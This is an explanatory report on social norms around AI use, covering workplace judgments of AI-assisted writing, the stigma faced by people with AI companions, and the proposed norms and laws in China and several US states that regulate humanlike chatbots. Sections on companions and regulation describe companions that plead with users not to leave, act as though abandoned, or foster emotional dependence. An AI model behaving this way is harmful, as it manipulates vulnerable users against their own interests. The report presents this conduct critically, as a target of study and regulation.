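PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a study in which people found AI-assisted messages effective but thought less of the managers who sent them.

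Senders often disapprove of their own use of AI. Danielle Hass, who studies consumer behaviour at Kennesaw State University, and her colleagues ran five experiments in which people imagined using AI to write emotional messages to loved ones. Hass told ABC News that they felt guilty, mainly because passing off the words as their own seemed dishonest. Admitting it should therefore ease their guilt, but Claessens's results suggest that recipients would still think less of them.

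Zhu and Molnar found that people seldom suspect AI in ordinary messages (University of Michigan, *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*). Because recipients rarely find out, the norm depends mostly on the sender's guilt. People who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who hadn't, so this guilt may not fade with use as the workplace penalty seems to.

But guilt doesn't always stop people. The artist Olivia Tai has invited passers-by in several American cities to put their AI secrets in a box. One confessed to having AI write a break-up text, and another to using ChatGPT for every text to a boyfriend.

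People excuse some uses of AI. NYIT's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) reports that Hass and her colleagues consider it acceptable for inspiration or brainstorming. Tai and Claessens would also excuse couples who use it because they don't share a native language, and people with dyslexia who need help with writing. These are their own opinions, not measurements of public attitudes, but they fit the idea that effort shows care. Someone who writes a love letter and has AI translate it has still put effort into deciding what to say. But people with dyslexia may have to reveal their condition to be excused, and some would rather not.

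Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests that people not use AI to write their wedding vows if they would be uncomfortable telling their partner they had.

### New manners at work

One emerging rule of workplace manners is not to send colleagues raw AI output. In a 2025 essay, *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the blogger Alex Martsinovich proposed passing on AI text only if the sender adopts it as their own or the recipient has agreed to receive it. Otherwise, the recipient may spend longer reading the text than the sender spent producing it.

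Researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. In their 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40 per cent said they had received some in the past month. They estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with on average, though irritated people may exaggerate. Their complaint is about the extra work it makes for them, not the sender's laziness.

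Another norm is to ask before bringing an AI note-taker to a meeting. Some of these programs join a video call as an extra participant, so everyone can see them and the host can remove them. Others record the sound on one person's computer without joining the call, which makes the norm harder to enforce because, as with camera glasses, people may not notice the recording. The law sometimes helps, since several American states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

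Bianca Wylie, whose company runs workshops on AI etiquette, argues in *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (In the Meantime) that offices lack agreed norms for AI and that people are afraid to raise the subject. A colleague who receives three pages of chatbot text may say nothing for fear of making a false accusation or seeming old-fashioned.

### Which norms prevent harm

Norms against sending unchecked AI text protect colleagues from losing time so that the sender can save it, and norms against secretly recording meetings protect people's choice about being recorded. A norm against using AI in a test of unaided skill is also useful, because the examiner needs to know what the candidate can do alone. Guilt about AI-written love letters can protect recipients from misjudging how much the sender cares about them.

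The competence penalty at work is harder to defend, because people impose it even when they can see how good the work is. The Chinese engineers thought the code about equally good but still thought less of its author. Almog's workers could see one another's accuracy and had money at stake, but they still marked down those who had relied on AI. This evidence weakens one possible defense of the penalty, that disapproving of all AI use discourages carelessness when colleagues can't easily tell careful use from careless use.

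A better defence of judging people for relying on AI is that they may stop learning to do the work themselves. These experiments did not test whether this happens. The risk, if serious, is greatest for beginners, but Reif and colleagues found that employees who used AI lost standing whatever their age.

Colleagues could instead judge the work and hold its author responsible for mistakes, as the Linux kernel project does with code. People would then have less reason to hide careful use of AI, and they couldn't blame the chatbot for careless mistakes. *Inspired or entitled?* suggests that colleagues may come to judge this way anyway, because once AI use becomes standard, it reveals less about a person, and what they produce with it matters more.

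## Stigma against people with AI companions

Colleagues who think less of someone for using AI are judging that person's skill or effort, but people with AI companions are judged more personally. Others assume they must be lonely, disturbed or unable to attract a real partner. This judgment fits Link and Phelan's account of stigma because it links a label to a negative stereotype and lowers the person's status. Users can usually avoid it by not telling anyone about their companion, since friends and family rarely see their conversations with the chatbot.

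### How common companions are and what people think of them

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Only 4 per cent used them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, has a broader definition, which covers anyone who uses a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes. The Social Science Research Council reports that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet meet this definition. Of 1,000 such people, 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15 per cent said the relationship was "more complicated" than that. These figures imply that about 8 per cent of American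 adults online consider a chatbot a friend, in line with Pew's results.

Estimates of AI romance vary much more. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots* describes a survey of 2,000 Americans under 40 in which 1 per cent said they had an AI companion and 7 per cent were open to a romantic one. But *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of Americans aged 18 to 30 in which 15 per cent of those with a human partner regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

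The two questions may have measured different things, since someone who role-plays a romance for fun may not think of the chatbot as a companion. Careless answers also inflate estimates of rare behaviour. If 2 per cent of people do something and 5 per cent of the rest tick the box by mistake, the poll's estimate will be nearly 7 per cent.

The public is mostly wary. In 2025 half of American adults told Pew that AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and only 5 per cent said it would improve it. Young people are more hopeful. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that almost half of the young adults in a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies expected AI romance to make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say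 they get emotional support* (2026) shows that young adults also turn to chatbots for comfort more often than older adults.

In Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* (2026), 24 per cent of Americans said that flirting with AI was cheating, and younger people were more likely to think so. More than a third of Generation Z called getting romantic with AI a dealbreaker. In another poll, cited by Gizmodo, 61 per cent of adults said that sexting or forming a romantic connection with a chatbot was cheating. People seem to be extending the old norm against cheating on a human partner to cover chatbots. That norm doesn't apply to a single person with an AI companion, who may face ridicule without having broken any rule that people agree on.

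### Mockery, secrecy and shame

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in AI romances when they were 18 to 25, most of whom they found on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote. One woman had watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support. Commenters wrote that nobody loved such people, and she began to wonder whether she was doing something wrong. A man in Brazil said the worst part was that he couldn't tell anyone, because they would call him crazy. Another man had artist friends who strongly opposed AI of any kind, so he told them he didn't use it. He said he hated "living a lie" but couldn't stop.

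Strangers can be much harsher than friends. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users recruited on Reddit. One had posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion and deleted it within two hours because of harassment. This person reported death threats, rape threats and threats to publish private details, and knew of a woman who got harassing letters by mail. Another interviewee, who had good relationships with other people, was most bothered by the assumption that anyone with an AI companion must be unable to get along with humans.

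Some users apply the stigma to themselves. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people, mostly women in their twenties, recruited mainly on RedNote. Several worried that their attachment was shameful or unhealthy. One man asked himself why he was talking to ChatGPT when he had friends. Others didn't know whether it was wrong to have a human partner and an AI partner at once, or whether an AI partner owed them loyalty. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and found that they also struggled to reconcile these relationships with social norms.

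Safety features can also make users feel stigmatized. When one of Eom's interviewees expressed an emotion to ChatGPT, it changed its tone and displayed a blue badge. The user felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling". Another interviewee preferred the fixed disclaimers on Google's Gemini, which warned users without changing how the chatbot talked.

Not everyone faces disapproval. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with AI companions for *Large Language Lovers*, several of whom also had a human partner. Only one had kept the AI relationship from a spouse, and one man said his wife didn't mind because she liked how happy it made him. Another interviewee told their adult children that the AI was for business. This person saw nothing wrong with the relationship but thought the children might.

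### Whether stigma reduces use or hides it

These five studies interviewed 104 people, all of whom had used chatbots heavily or formed relationships with them. Someone who never tried a companion for fear of ridicule could not have taken part, and someone who tried one, felt embarrassed and quit within a week would be unlikely to. The interviews therefore mostly show how stigma affects people who weren't deterred by it, and they can't show how many others were.

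In Chen and Hiniker's study, six of the 16 relationships had ended, which gives some idea of why people leave. One woman no longer needed the distraction once she had recovered from a break-up. A man lost interest when his exams were over, and another woman missed doing things together in person. The man who lied to his artist friends stopped out of shame, but he felt lonely and went back. Shame was clearly painful for these users, but it seldom seems to have ended the relationship.

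Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions about who influenced the relationship. On average, respondents rated their own influence highest, followed by that of the companion, the company that ran it and their online community. Friends and family came last, as one would expect if users hide the relationship from people who might object. However, people whose friends had talked them out of having a companion would probably not have answered the survey.

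Only their own guilt restrains users who keep quiet about their AI companions, and it has to outweigh the benefit of having someone to talk to at any hour. That benefit is greatest for lonely people, and stigma may increase it, because a user who avoids friends for fear of mockery has fewer people to talk to and more reason to open the app. Eom and colleagues also argue that users who can't discuss their companions openly become more dependent on the relationship, because they lose outside opinions that might help them judge it.

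Secrecy also makes it harder for other people to help. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked intensely to a Character.AI chatbot for months before he died by suicide. His family sued the company in October 2024. The New York Times reported that his parents and friends hadn't known he had fallen for a chatbot. Nobody can tell whether he would have told them if such attachments carried less shame, since teenagers keep many things from their parents.

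People are drawn to chatbots partly because they don't feel judged by them. In the Elon survey, one person who told AI things they wouldn't tell others wrote that it was easier to ask questions "without feeling judged". The Brazilian man in Chen and Hiniker's study had once told a girlfriend a secret, which spread through his whole circle of friends. He reasoned that an AI company would have no interest in gossiping about him.

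### Communities that approve

Users who can't talk to friends can find approval online. The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 75,000 members, though not all of them necessarily have a companion. Lee and colleagues analysed 41,867 of its posts and comments, using software that scores the emotional tone of words. Compared with the forum's average, discussions of outsiders' reactions used language that was more negative (by 0.27 standard deviations), more agitated (by 0.41), and conveyed more control (by 0.54). The researchers concluded that trolling upset members but also roused them to defend AI companionship.

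In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese-language community on RedNote and interviewed 30 people there who were in AI romances. Interest had grown after a user called Lisa posted about her relationship with a version of ChatGPT and attracted more than ten million views. Members exchange instructions for shaping a companion's personality, celebrate relationship milestones and help one another when a software update changes a partner's character.

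Such communities change members' expectations about other people. Someone who thought they were the only person in love with a chatbot finds thousands of others who are, and who see nothing wrong with it. Once members care more about the community's opinion than about what friends or strangers think, outside disapproval affects them much less. Attacks from outside may speed this up by driving members into more private spaces. Lee's interviewees tended to prefer invitation-only forums because they expected harassment on public ones.

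These communities restrain their members too. Lee and colleagues asked forum moderators to review their survey. After concerns that some questions implied AI was conscious, the researchers left those questions out of the versions for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and another forum. Ordinary members can be harsher. One interviewee said that people who suggest on Reddit that their companion is more than a machine are often told they are mentally ill and should "go touch grass". After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, leaving many users distraught, moderators of its Reddit forum pinned suicide hotline numbers.

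Experienced users are often sceptical of their own companions. One of Eom's interviewees, who was enthusiastic about AI in general, wanted researchers to treat addiction as a harm in itself. Others called their companions "yes men" and got criticism only when they asked for it. A person who builds companions for others told Lee and colleagues that people who role-play relationships would be less likely to become over-reliant if they understood how language models work. People may find such advice easier to accept from someone who has a companion than from someone who despises the idea.

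It is less clear whether veterans persuade anyone to spend less time with a companion, since most of these examples concern false beliefs about AI or crises. People who decide to leave may also stop posting, so newcomers hear mainly from those who stayed.

Companies that run forums for their own products have a further reason to discourage criticism. Two of Eom's interviewees said that developers of the companion app Nomi had become hostile to users who reported problems, and one said the developers deleted negative posts.

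### How using a chatbot changes what people accept

Stigma might also fade because people who try chatbots come to see them differently. *Tailored to you* (2026), by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested something close to this. In the experiment, 992 people talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. They discussed their relationships with other people, including subjects such as setting boundaries, forgiving someone and planning a difficult talk.

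The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The first group's chatbot had no memory of previous days, the second's received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Before the first conversation and after the last, everyone rated how comfortable they were with four statements about what is acceptable for people to do.

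| It is acceptable for people to | Average rise (points) | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Seek advice from AI | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Seek emotional support and care from AI | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Have friendships with AI | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Share intimate information with AI | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The right-hand column divides each rise by how much the change varied from person to person, which can be calculated from the published standard errors. By this measure, the rise was small for advice and moderate for sharing intimate information. Participants also felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, with their ratings on a seven-step picture scale of closeness rising by about 0.15 of a step per session.

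All three groups used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that using one caused the rise in acceptance. Answering the same questions twice can change people's answers, and participants may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. They had also just been paid to tell a chatbot about their private lives for five days, which gave them a reason to decide that doing so was fine. About 10 per cent of those who started dropped out, perhaps including some who disliked the experience. A fourth group that spent the same time writing a diary would have helped separate these explanations.

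The random assignment does test the effect of personalisation. By the end, people whose chatbot remembered them were slightly less accepting of seeking advice (by 0.22 points) and care (by 0.18) from AI than people whose chatbot did not. The groups did not clearly differ on friendship or intimate sharing. A chatbot's memory is therefore unlikely to explain the overall rise, though these comparisons were exploratory and the small differences could be due to chance.

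Akbulut and colleagues also report that participants in the two groups whose chatbots had no questionnaire profile became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The third group, whose chatbot had a profile, did not. Its final comfort with consulting experts was 0.30 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of the group whose chatbot had no memory. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a bank of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a human adviser.

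The four statements measured what participants themselves found acceptable, not what they thought others accept. Five days of private conversation would hardly change their beliefs about others. If more people try chatbots and come to approve of AI friendship without saying so, the result could be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people approve but wrongly believe that most others don't, because the users who could correct that belief stay quiet.

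### Warning or injury

Critics of AI companions can see the stigma as a useful warning. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) argue that these relationships have no natural end, that a company can shut a companion down at any time, and that users may feel obliged to protect it. Some Replika users have said they feel guilty at the thought of "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account. Knox and colleagues fear that such traits could reduce users' autonomy and weaken their ties to other people, though they present most of these links as hypotheses to test.

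Several of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described harms of this kind. One woman stopped playing video games and calling her friends so that she could text her companion every night until she fell asleep. Another compared leaving hers to coming off drugs. A friend who objects may be helping them, as a friend who comments on someone's drinking might.

Yet most of the same 16 people thought the relationship had helped them overall. They said it had eased their anxiety, taught them social skills and made them more confident, in some cases enough to wait for a human partner who would treat them well. Eight of Lee's 13 interviewees volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and about half described past trauma. One called the AI relationship the most healing they had ever had. If companions help people like these, stigma falls on those who have few alternatives and adds to the isolation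 that led them to AI.

Larger studies support parts of both views. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a short time. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, but even a few such cases would matter a great deal.

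Longer-term results are less encouraging. In a month-long British trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, people became attached to chatbots that behaved as if they wanted a relationship, but their social and emotional health did not improve. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and found that those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively and confided in it a lot. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion, so the survey doesn't show that companions made them unhappy. Pang and colleagues think the results conflict partly because a companion amplifies the user's existing emotional state.

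The evidence justifies concern about heavy use by people who are withdrawing from others, but not treating everyone with a companion as ill. Someone worried about a friend can ask whether they are still sleeping, working and seeing people, and is more likely to get an honest answer if they don't call the friend crazy. As with gambling, people could also direct their disapproval at companies, such as those whose companions plead with users not to leave.

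None of these studies measured whether stigma prevents harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow lonely people who are considering an AI companion, including those too embarrassed to use one, and see whether they find human company or stay lonely. The researchers would also have to separate the effects of the companion from those of hiding it. If shame and secrecy make users unhappy, some of the low well-being reported in surveys comes from how other people treat them.

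## Proposed norms for humanlike AI and the laws passed alongside them

Stigma falls on anyone with an AI companion, however they use it. A norm about particular conduct would be more useful. Several writers have proposed such norms for humanlike AI, meaning AI that presents a personality, feelings or a social relationship as a person would. Some of the proposals are about how people use it, and others are about what companies build. Lawmakers in China and several American states have also written rules, mostly for companies.

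### Taboos for users

In *A case for AI taboos*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider begins with a familiar character who uses chatbots constantly and claims to be too careful to be harmed, though everyone else can see otherwise. Taboos protect people who misjudge themselves like this because they forbid more than the harmful act itself. Schneider's main example is idolatry. The Abrahamic religions feared that people would worship things they had made, and their strictest rules banned all statues, even those nobody worshipped.

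Schneider proposes five taboos for AI. Two resemble the new office manners against sending colleagues raw AI output and demanding more of their attention than the sender gave. A third would make it embarrassing to promote a project with fewer than two human participants, and a fourth would stop employers and schools from requiring people to automate their own work. The fifth, "Name not your bots with personlike names", bears most directly on AI companions. Schneider proposes it because people of all ages are forming relationships with chatbots that could replace relationships with humans. A stricter version might forbid bots to say "I", and Schneider mentions a theologian who would ban chat-like interactions altogether.

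Anyone can tell whether a company has followed the naming rule, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and Anthropic did not with Claude. But companion apps generally let users choose a name, and nobody else has to hear it. Clare Huntington, a law professor who studies AI companions, created one and named it Edith. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she describes texting Edith for about 35 minutes on the subway after something at work had annoyed her, and feeling better by the time she got off. Other passengers would have seen only that she was using her phone.

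Names may also matter less than Schneider hopes. Several of the users described in the previous section became attached to ChatGPT, even though its name does not sound human. If they later gave it a more personal name, they may have done so because they were already attached.

Schneider admits that taboos can stifle creativity, rest on bad reasoning or outlive their purpose, and that people have enforced them by stoning and shunning. He isn't sure he would stand by the five he proposes. He still believes that breaking a taboo must carry a penalty, though it can be moderate and even compassionate. But some users of AI companions already face harassment online, and a taboo on naming a bot could give the harassers another excuse.

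### Different norms for different roles

A ban on human names treats a homework tutor and an AI girlfriend alike. People may want different norms for them, since they already hold different human relationships to different standards. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe each kind of relationship by how far people expect it to serve four functions:

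- care, which means meeting someone's needs without expecting anything back;
- transaction, which means keeping track of favours so that exchanges stay fair;
- hierarchy, in which one person has authority over the other;
- mating, which covers sex and finding or keeping a partner.

In an earlier study, Americans thought siblings should show strong care and little transaction or hierarchy, and they firmly rejected mating between them. Such expectations predicted how other people judged particular acts. Refusing a reasonable order seemed worse in strongly hierarchical relationships, such as boss and employee, while neglecting someone's emotional needs seemed worse between friends.

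This approach would forbid an AI tutor from flirting but might allow an AI romantic companion to. Privacy standards would also vary with the AI's role. People may tell a friendly office chatbot things they would keep from a colleague, so an employer who installs one may need to protect the data more strictly.

Human norms don't transfer neatly to AI, though. Reinecke and colleagues assume that AI will not become sentient in the foreseeable future. If so, it has no needs for a user to meet, and care can only go from the AI to the user. Transactions also work differently, because a user who repays an AI companion's kindness by renewing a subscription is paying the company.

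The paper proposes research and has no results of its own on AI. Participants would rate how far each function should apply to an AI friend, tutor or supervisor, and researchers would test whether the ratings predict what other people condemn. Reinecke and colleagues want to know what people find intuitive before deciding which norms to adopt. But intuitions could be a poor guide if people come to like AI partners that never need anything. Reinecke and colleagues themselves ask whether people will begin to expect humans to act more like AI.

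An AI's role can also change in ways that only the user and the company can know about. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* gives the examples of a writing assistant that becomes a confidant and a study bot that becomes a friend. By contrast, parents and colleagues know what a human teacher's role is, so they can recognise when a teacher oversteps it.

Everyday manners may conflict with Schneider's taboos. Most Britons are polite to chatbots, and some even apologise to them, according to Moore (2026), *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*. This politeness treats the chatbot as someone, which a ban on human names tries to prevent. Much of it is probably habit, and Reinecke and colleagues cite evidence that people can act as though an AI wants money while denying that it has desires. But some people defend politeness on principle. Dataconomy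 reports that Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, which researches the possible welfare of AI systems, thinks treating AI models with respect can do good whether or not they are conscious.

### A norm against AI that seems conscious

In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, asks the whole AI industry to adopt a norm against building "seemingly conscious AI". He uses the term for a system that has no consciousness but imitates it so well that its claims to have feelings are as convincing as a person's.

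He thinks that developers could build such a system within two or three years, mostly from existing parts, including fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, and the ability to set goals and act on them. Memory is especially important because a chatbot that remembers what it said it liked last month can stay consistent, and over time its stated preferences start to look like evidence of a self.

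Suleyman fears that many people will believe in this illusion and campaign for AI rights, which would divide society and distract it from the needs of humans and animals. He asks companies not to claim or suggest that their AI is conscious. He says their products should never claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want independence from humans. He also wants designers to build in moments that break the illusion, and says the law might have to require this.

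The rule against claiming feelings is fairly clear, and anyone can test it by asking a chatbot whether it has them. The broader norm is much vaguer, because Suleyman also wants to build the most supportive AI companion he can, and he considers memory and autonomy useful when done well. In IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at the company, sees merit in removing phrases such as "I feel". But she warns that the illusion of consciousness can arise unintentionally when a product combines features that are each useful, whereas Suleyman insists it will appear only if someone engineers it. If Rossi is right, a company could break the norm by accident, and one that broke it on purpose could say it had only wanted to make its product more helpful.

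In the essay, Suleyman also attacks research on "model welfare", the idea that people may owe moral consideration to AI systems that might be conscious. He calls this "both premature, and frankly dangerous". Schiavo replies in AI News' *Industry Reacts to Microsoft's Warning on Seemingly Conscious AI* that researchers can study AI welfare while also protecting users from delusions.

Few philosophers thought AI was conscious before chatbots became popular. In a 2020 survey, about 3 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI was conscious, and 82 per cent rejected or leaned against it (cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)).

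Concern for users and concern for AI can lead to the same design rule. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed that developers design AI to evoke emotional reactions that fit its real moral standing, so that a chatbot without feelings does not make users pity it and one with feelings does not hide them. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) also combines these concerns in a precautionary framework. Under this framework, developers should document design choices that bear on consciousness and be open about the nature of the system's emotional responses with users who form emotional bonds with it, even when the evidence for consciousness is weak.

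The two concerns lead to conflicting norms about what a chatbot may say about itself. If developers train every system to deny that it suffers, those denials will be useless as evidence if a later system can suffer. Companies have already taken different sides. Days before Suleyman's essay appeared, Anthropic gave its Claude model the ability to end conversations, mainly for the model's own welfare, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any welfare to protect, but users may conclude that it does when it ends a conversation for that reason.

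### Whether companies keep their own norms

Some companies have adopted narrower norms. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI* that Suleyman said in October 2025 that Microsoft would not follow xAI and OpenAI into erotic chatbots. eWeek's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Rejects Robot Consciousness Hype* adds that Microsoft was not pursuing the market for AI romance. Microsoft probably lost little business by this, since it sells much of its AI to employers, few of whom want a flirtatious assistant for their staff. That same week, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico, which reacts as people talk to it. Mico is not a romantic partner, but its expressive face is in some tension with a norm against making AI seem like a person.

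OpenAI found it harder to limit humanlike behaviour. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes how its GPT-4o model strongly simulated emotion and attachment. When OpenAI toned this down, users protested and some reported a sense of loss. The company then brought back features that encouraged intimacy, while improving how it handled users in distress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT could act like a friend if users wanted, and announced erotica for verified adults. Replika similarly restored erotic role-play to existing customers within weeks of removing it.

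In both cases customers punished the company for its restraint. A company may want the public's esteem, but it depends more on the people who use its product, and many of them like the behaviour the norm would forbid.

OpenAI's own rules still go further than American law in some ways. The model is supposed to respect users' relationships with other people and respond to signs of emotional reliance. The company can also move a severely distressed user to a less emotive model. Fraser and colleagues consider this the most advanced approach to unhealthy chatbot relationships, but outsiders can neither see how consistently OpenAI follows its rules nor enforce them.

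### China's rules on companions

China has made some of these norms compulsory. Its Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude services that don't provide this interaction, such as customer service, work assistants and educational tools.

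The law therefore depends on an AI's role, much as Reinecke and colleagues suggest, and officials have to decide when a conversation becomes emotional. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were in draft. A conversation would count as emotional if it met at least two of three conditions: the AI was detecting the user's emotions, the results affected its replies, and it used a structured empathetic style. A work assistant that noticed a user's frustration and simplified its answers could meet the first two conditions without being a companion.

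Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other humanlike services, and all minors must use a special mode with time limits. Parents can block particular characters and see summaries of their child's use.

The rules also protect adults. Companies must not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships. When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation. The rules also require reminders after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins links this requirement to signs of dependence, while Just Security says it applies to everyone. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the company must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

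Companies must give older users guidance on healthy use, display clear warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. The draft would also have banned AI from imitating an older user's relatives, but Latham & Watkins list no such ban in the final version. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) includes companionship for the elderly among the uses that the rules still encourage.

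Companies quickly changed their products in response to the law. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its custom AI characters on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, closed theirs around the July deadline. Some users had ten days to part with a character they regarded as a lover or had modelled on a dead relative. Others, including some parents of young children, were relieved.

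It is less clear that users became less dependent. ByteDance sent users of its Doubao app to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that the app "may" check ages, and children could register with an adult's identity or phone number. Smaller companion apps also kept running. The safety assessments that companies must file do not treat emotional dependence as a separate category, so regulators may struggle to tell whether it has fallen.

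The fines are small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a breach harms someone's life or health. But regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules. Both are much more serious threats to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### California and New York

California's SB 243 and New York's companion law cover less than China's rules and rely more on action after something has gone wrong.

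| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | July 2026 | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| General-purpose chatbots | Covered if they provide continuing emotional interaction | Apparently covered | Unclear |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | For everyone | For known minors, and for adults who might be misled | For everyone, at the start and every three hours |
| Sexual or romantic use by minors | No virtual partners | Safeguards against sexually explicit material | No specific rule |
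| Emotional dependence in adults | Companies must not induce it | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Main enforcement | Regulators and app stores | Lawsuits by people harmed | The state attorney general |

Both American laws require companies to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, but a small difference in wording could change which systems each law covers. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" tasks such as research or improving efficiency, while California exempts only those used solely for such purposes. People use ChatGPT for both work and friendship, so California's law seems to cover it, but New York's might not.

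California was the first to include protections specifically for minors, and it lets injured people sue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Companies must start sending the state annual reports in July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The reports will cover how companies deal with suicide risk, so they will reveal little about dependence.

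The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* describes a further bill that would strengthen the rules on sexually explicit exchanges with minors. Oregon and Washington have passed laws, effective 1 January 2027, that also restrict the use of manipulative tactics on minors, such as messages in which a companion acts as if the user has abandoned it.

Federal enforcement has been slow. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed the safety of their companion chatbots. Nearly a year later, Just Security found that the inquiry had led to no new rule, settlement or enforcement action. Sewell Setzer's family settled their lawsuit, but they filed it before either state's companion chatbot law existed.

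### Why telling users it is AI may not help

Notices can stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but most people with AI companions already know they are talking to an AI. Frei and Sparzynski (2025) point out in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* that some laws require no notice when this is obvious. Someone who has designed their own AI partner may therefore never receive one, however attached they become.

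Knowing that a companion is a machine does not prevent attachment either. People responded emotionally even to Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Fraser and colleagues explain that users may choose to treat a conversation as human because they enjoy it more, much as readers can cry over a character in a novel. A notice could even backfire. Frei and Sparzynski cite research in which knowing that a chatbot was artificial increased trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people.

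Suleyman's moments of disruption have the same problem. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that reminders might be limited to emotional or intimate conversations, where they are most relevant. But reminders may also hurt users most in those conversations, as ChatGPT's blue badge hurt one user.

Fraser and colleagues still support notices because they cost little and may help some users. A proposed North Carolina law would make the notices more informative by requiring AI companions to disclose that they are statistical models and do not feel love. This is close to Suleyman's norm, but it still relies on users changing their behaviour because of something most of them have already heard.

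### Borrowing from family law

Huntington (2025), in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, looks for stronger tools in family law. The state regulates relationships that many people think of as private. It decides who may marry, protects people from violent partners and makes parents send their children to school. It does so partly because attachment helps people flourish but also leaves them vulnerable, especially when one side has more power. Huntington argues that both points apply to AI companions. Users may feel close to a chatbot, but she says their relationship is really with a technology company, which knows their secrets and wants to make money.

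Human therapists must qualify for a licence before they can practise, but companies have been able to sell therapy chatbots without a similar check. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, an earlier draft of the article, Huntington suggests requiring evidence that a therapy bot works and forbidding it to have romantic or sexual conversations. Human therapists already follow a rule against mixing therapy with romance, so the ban would turn an existing norm for therapists into a condition of selling the bot.

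Huntington's case is also strong for children. She describes a companion called "Possessive Boyfriend" whose behaviour matched the warning signs listed by an American domestic violence hotline. The company later restricted minors' access to it, but she argues that the state shouldn't wait for companies to act. She also expects regulation to have an expressive effect by warning parents that the technology carries risks.

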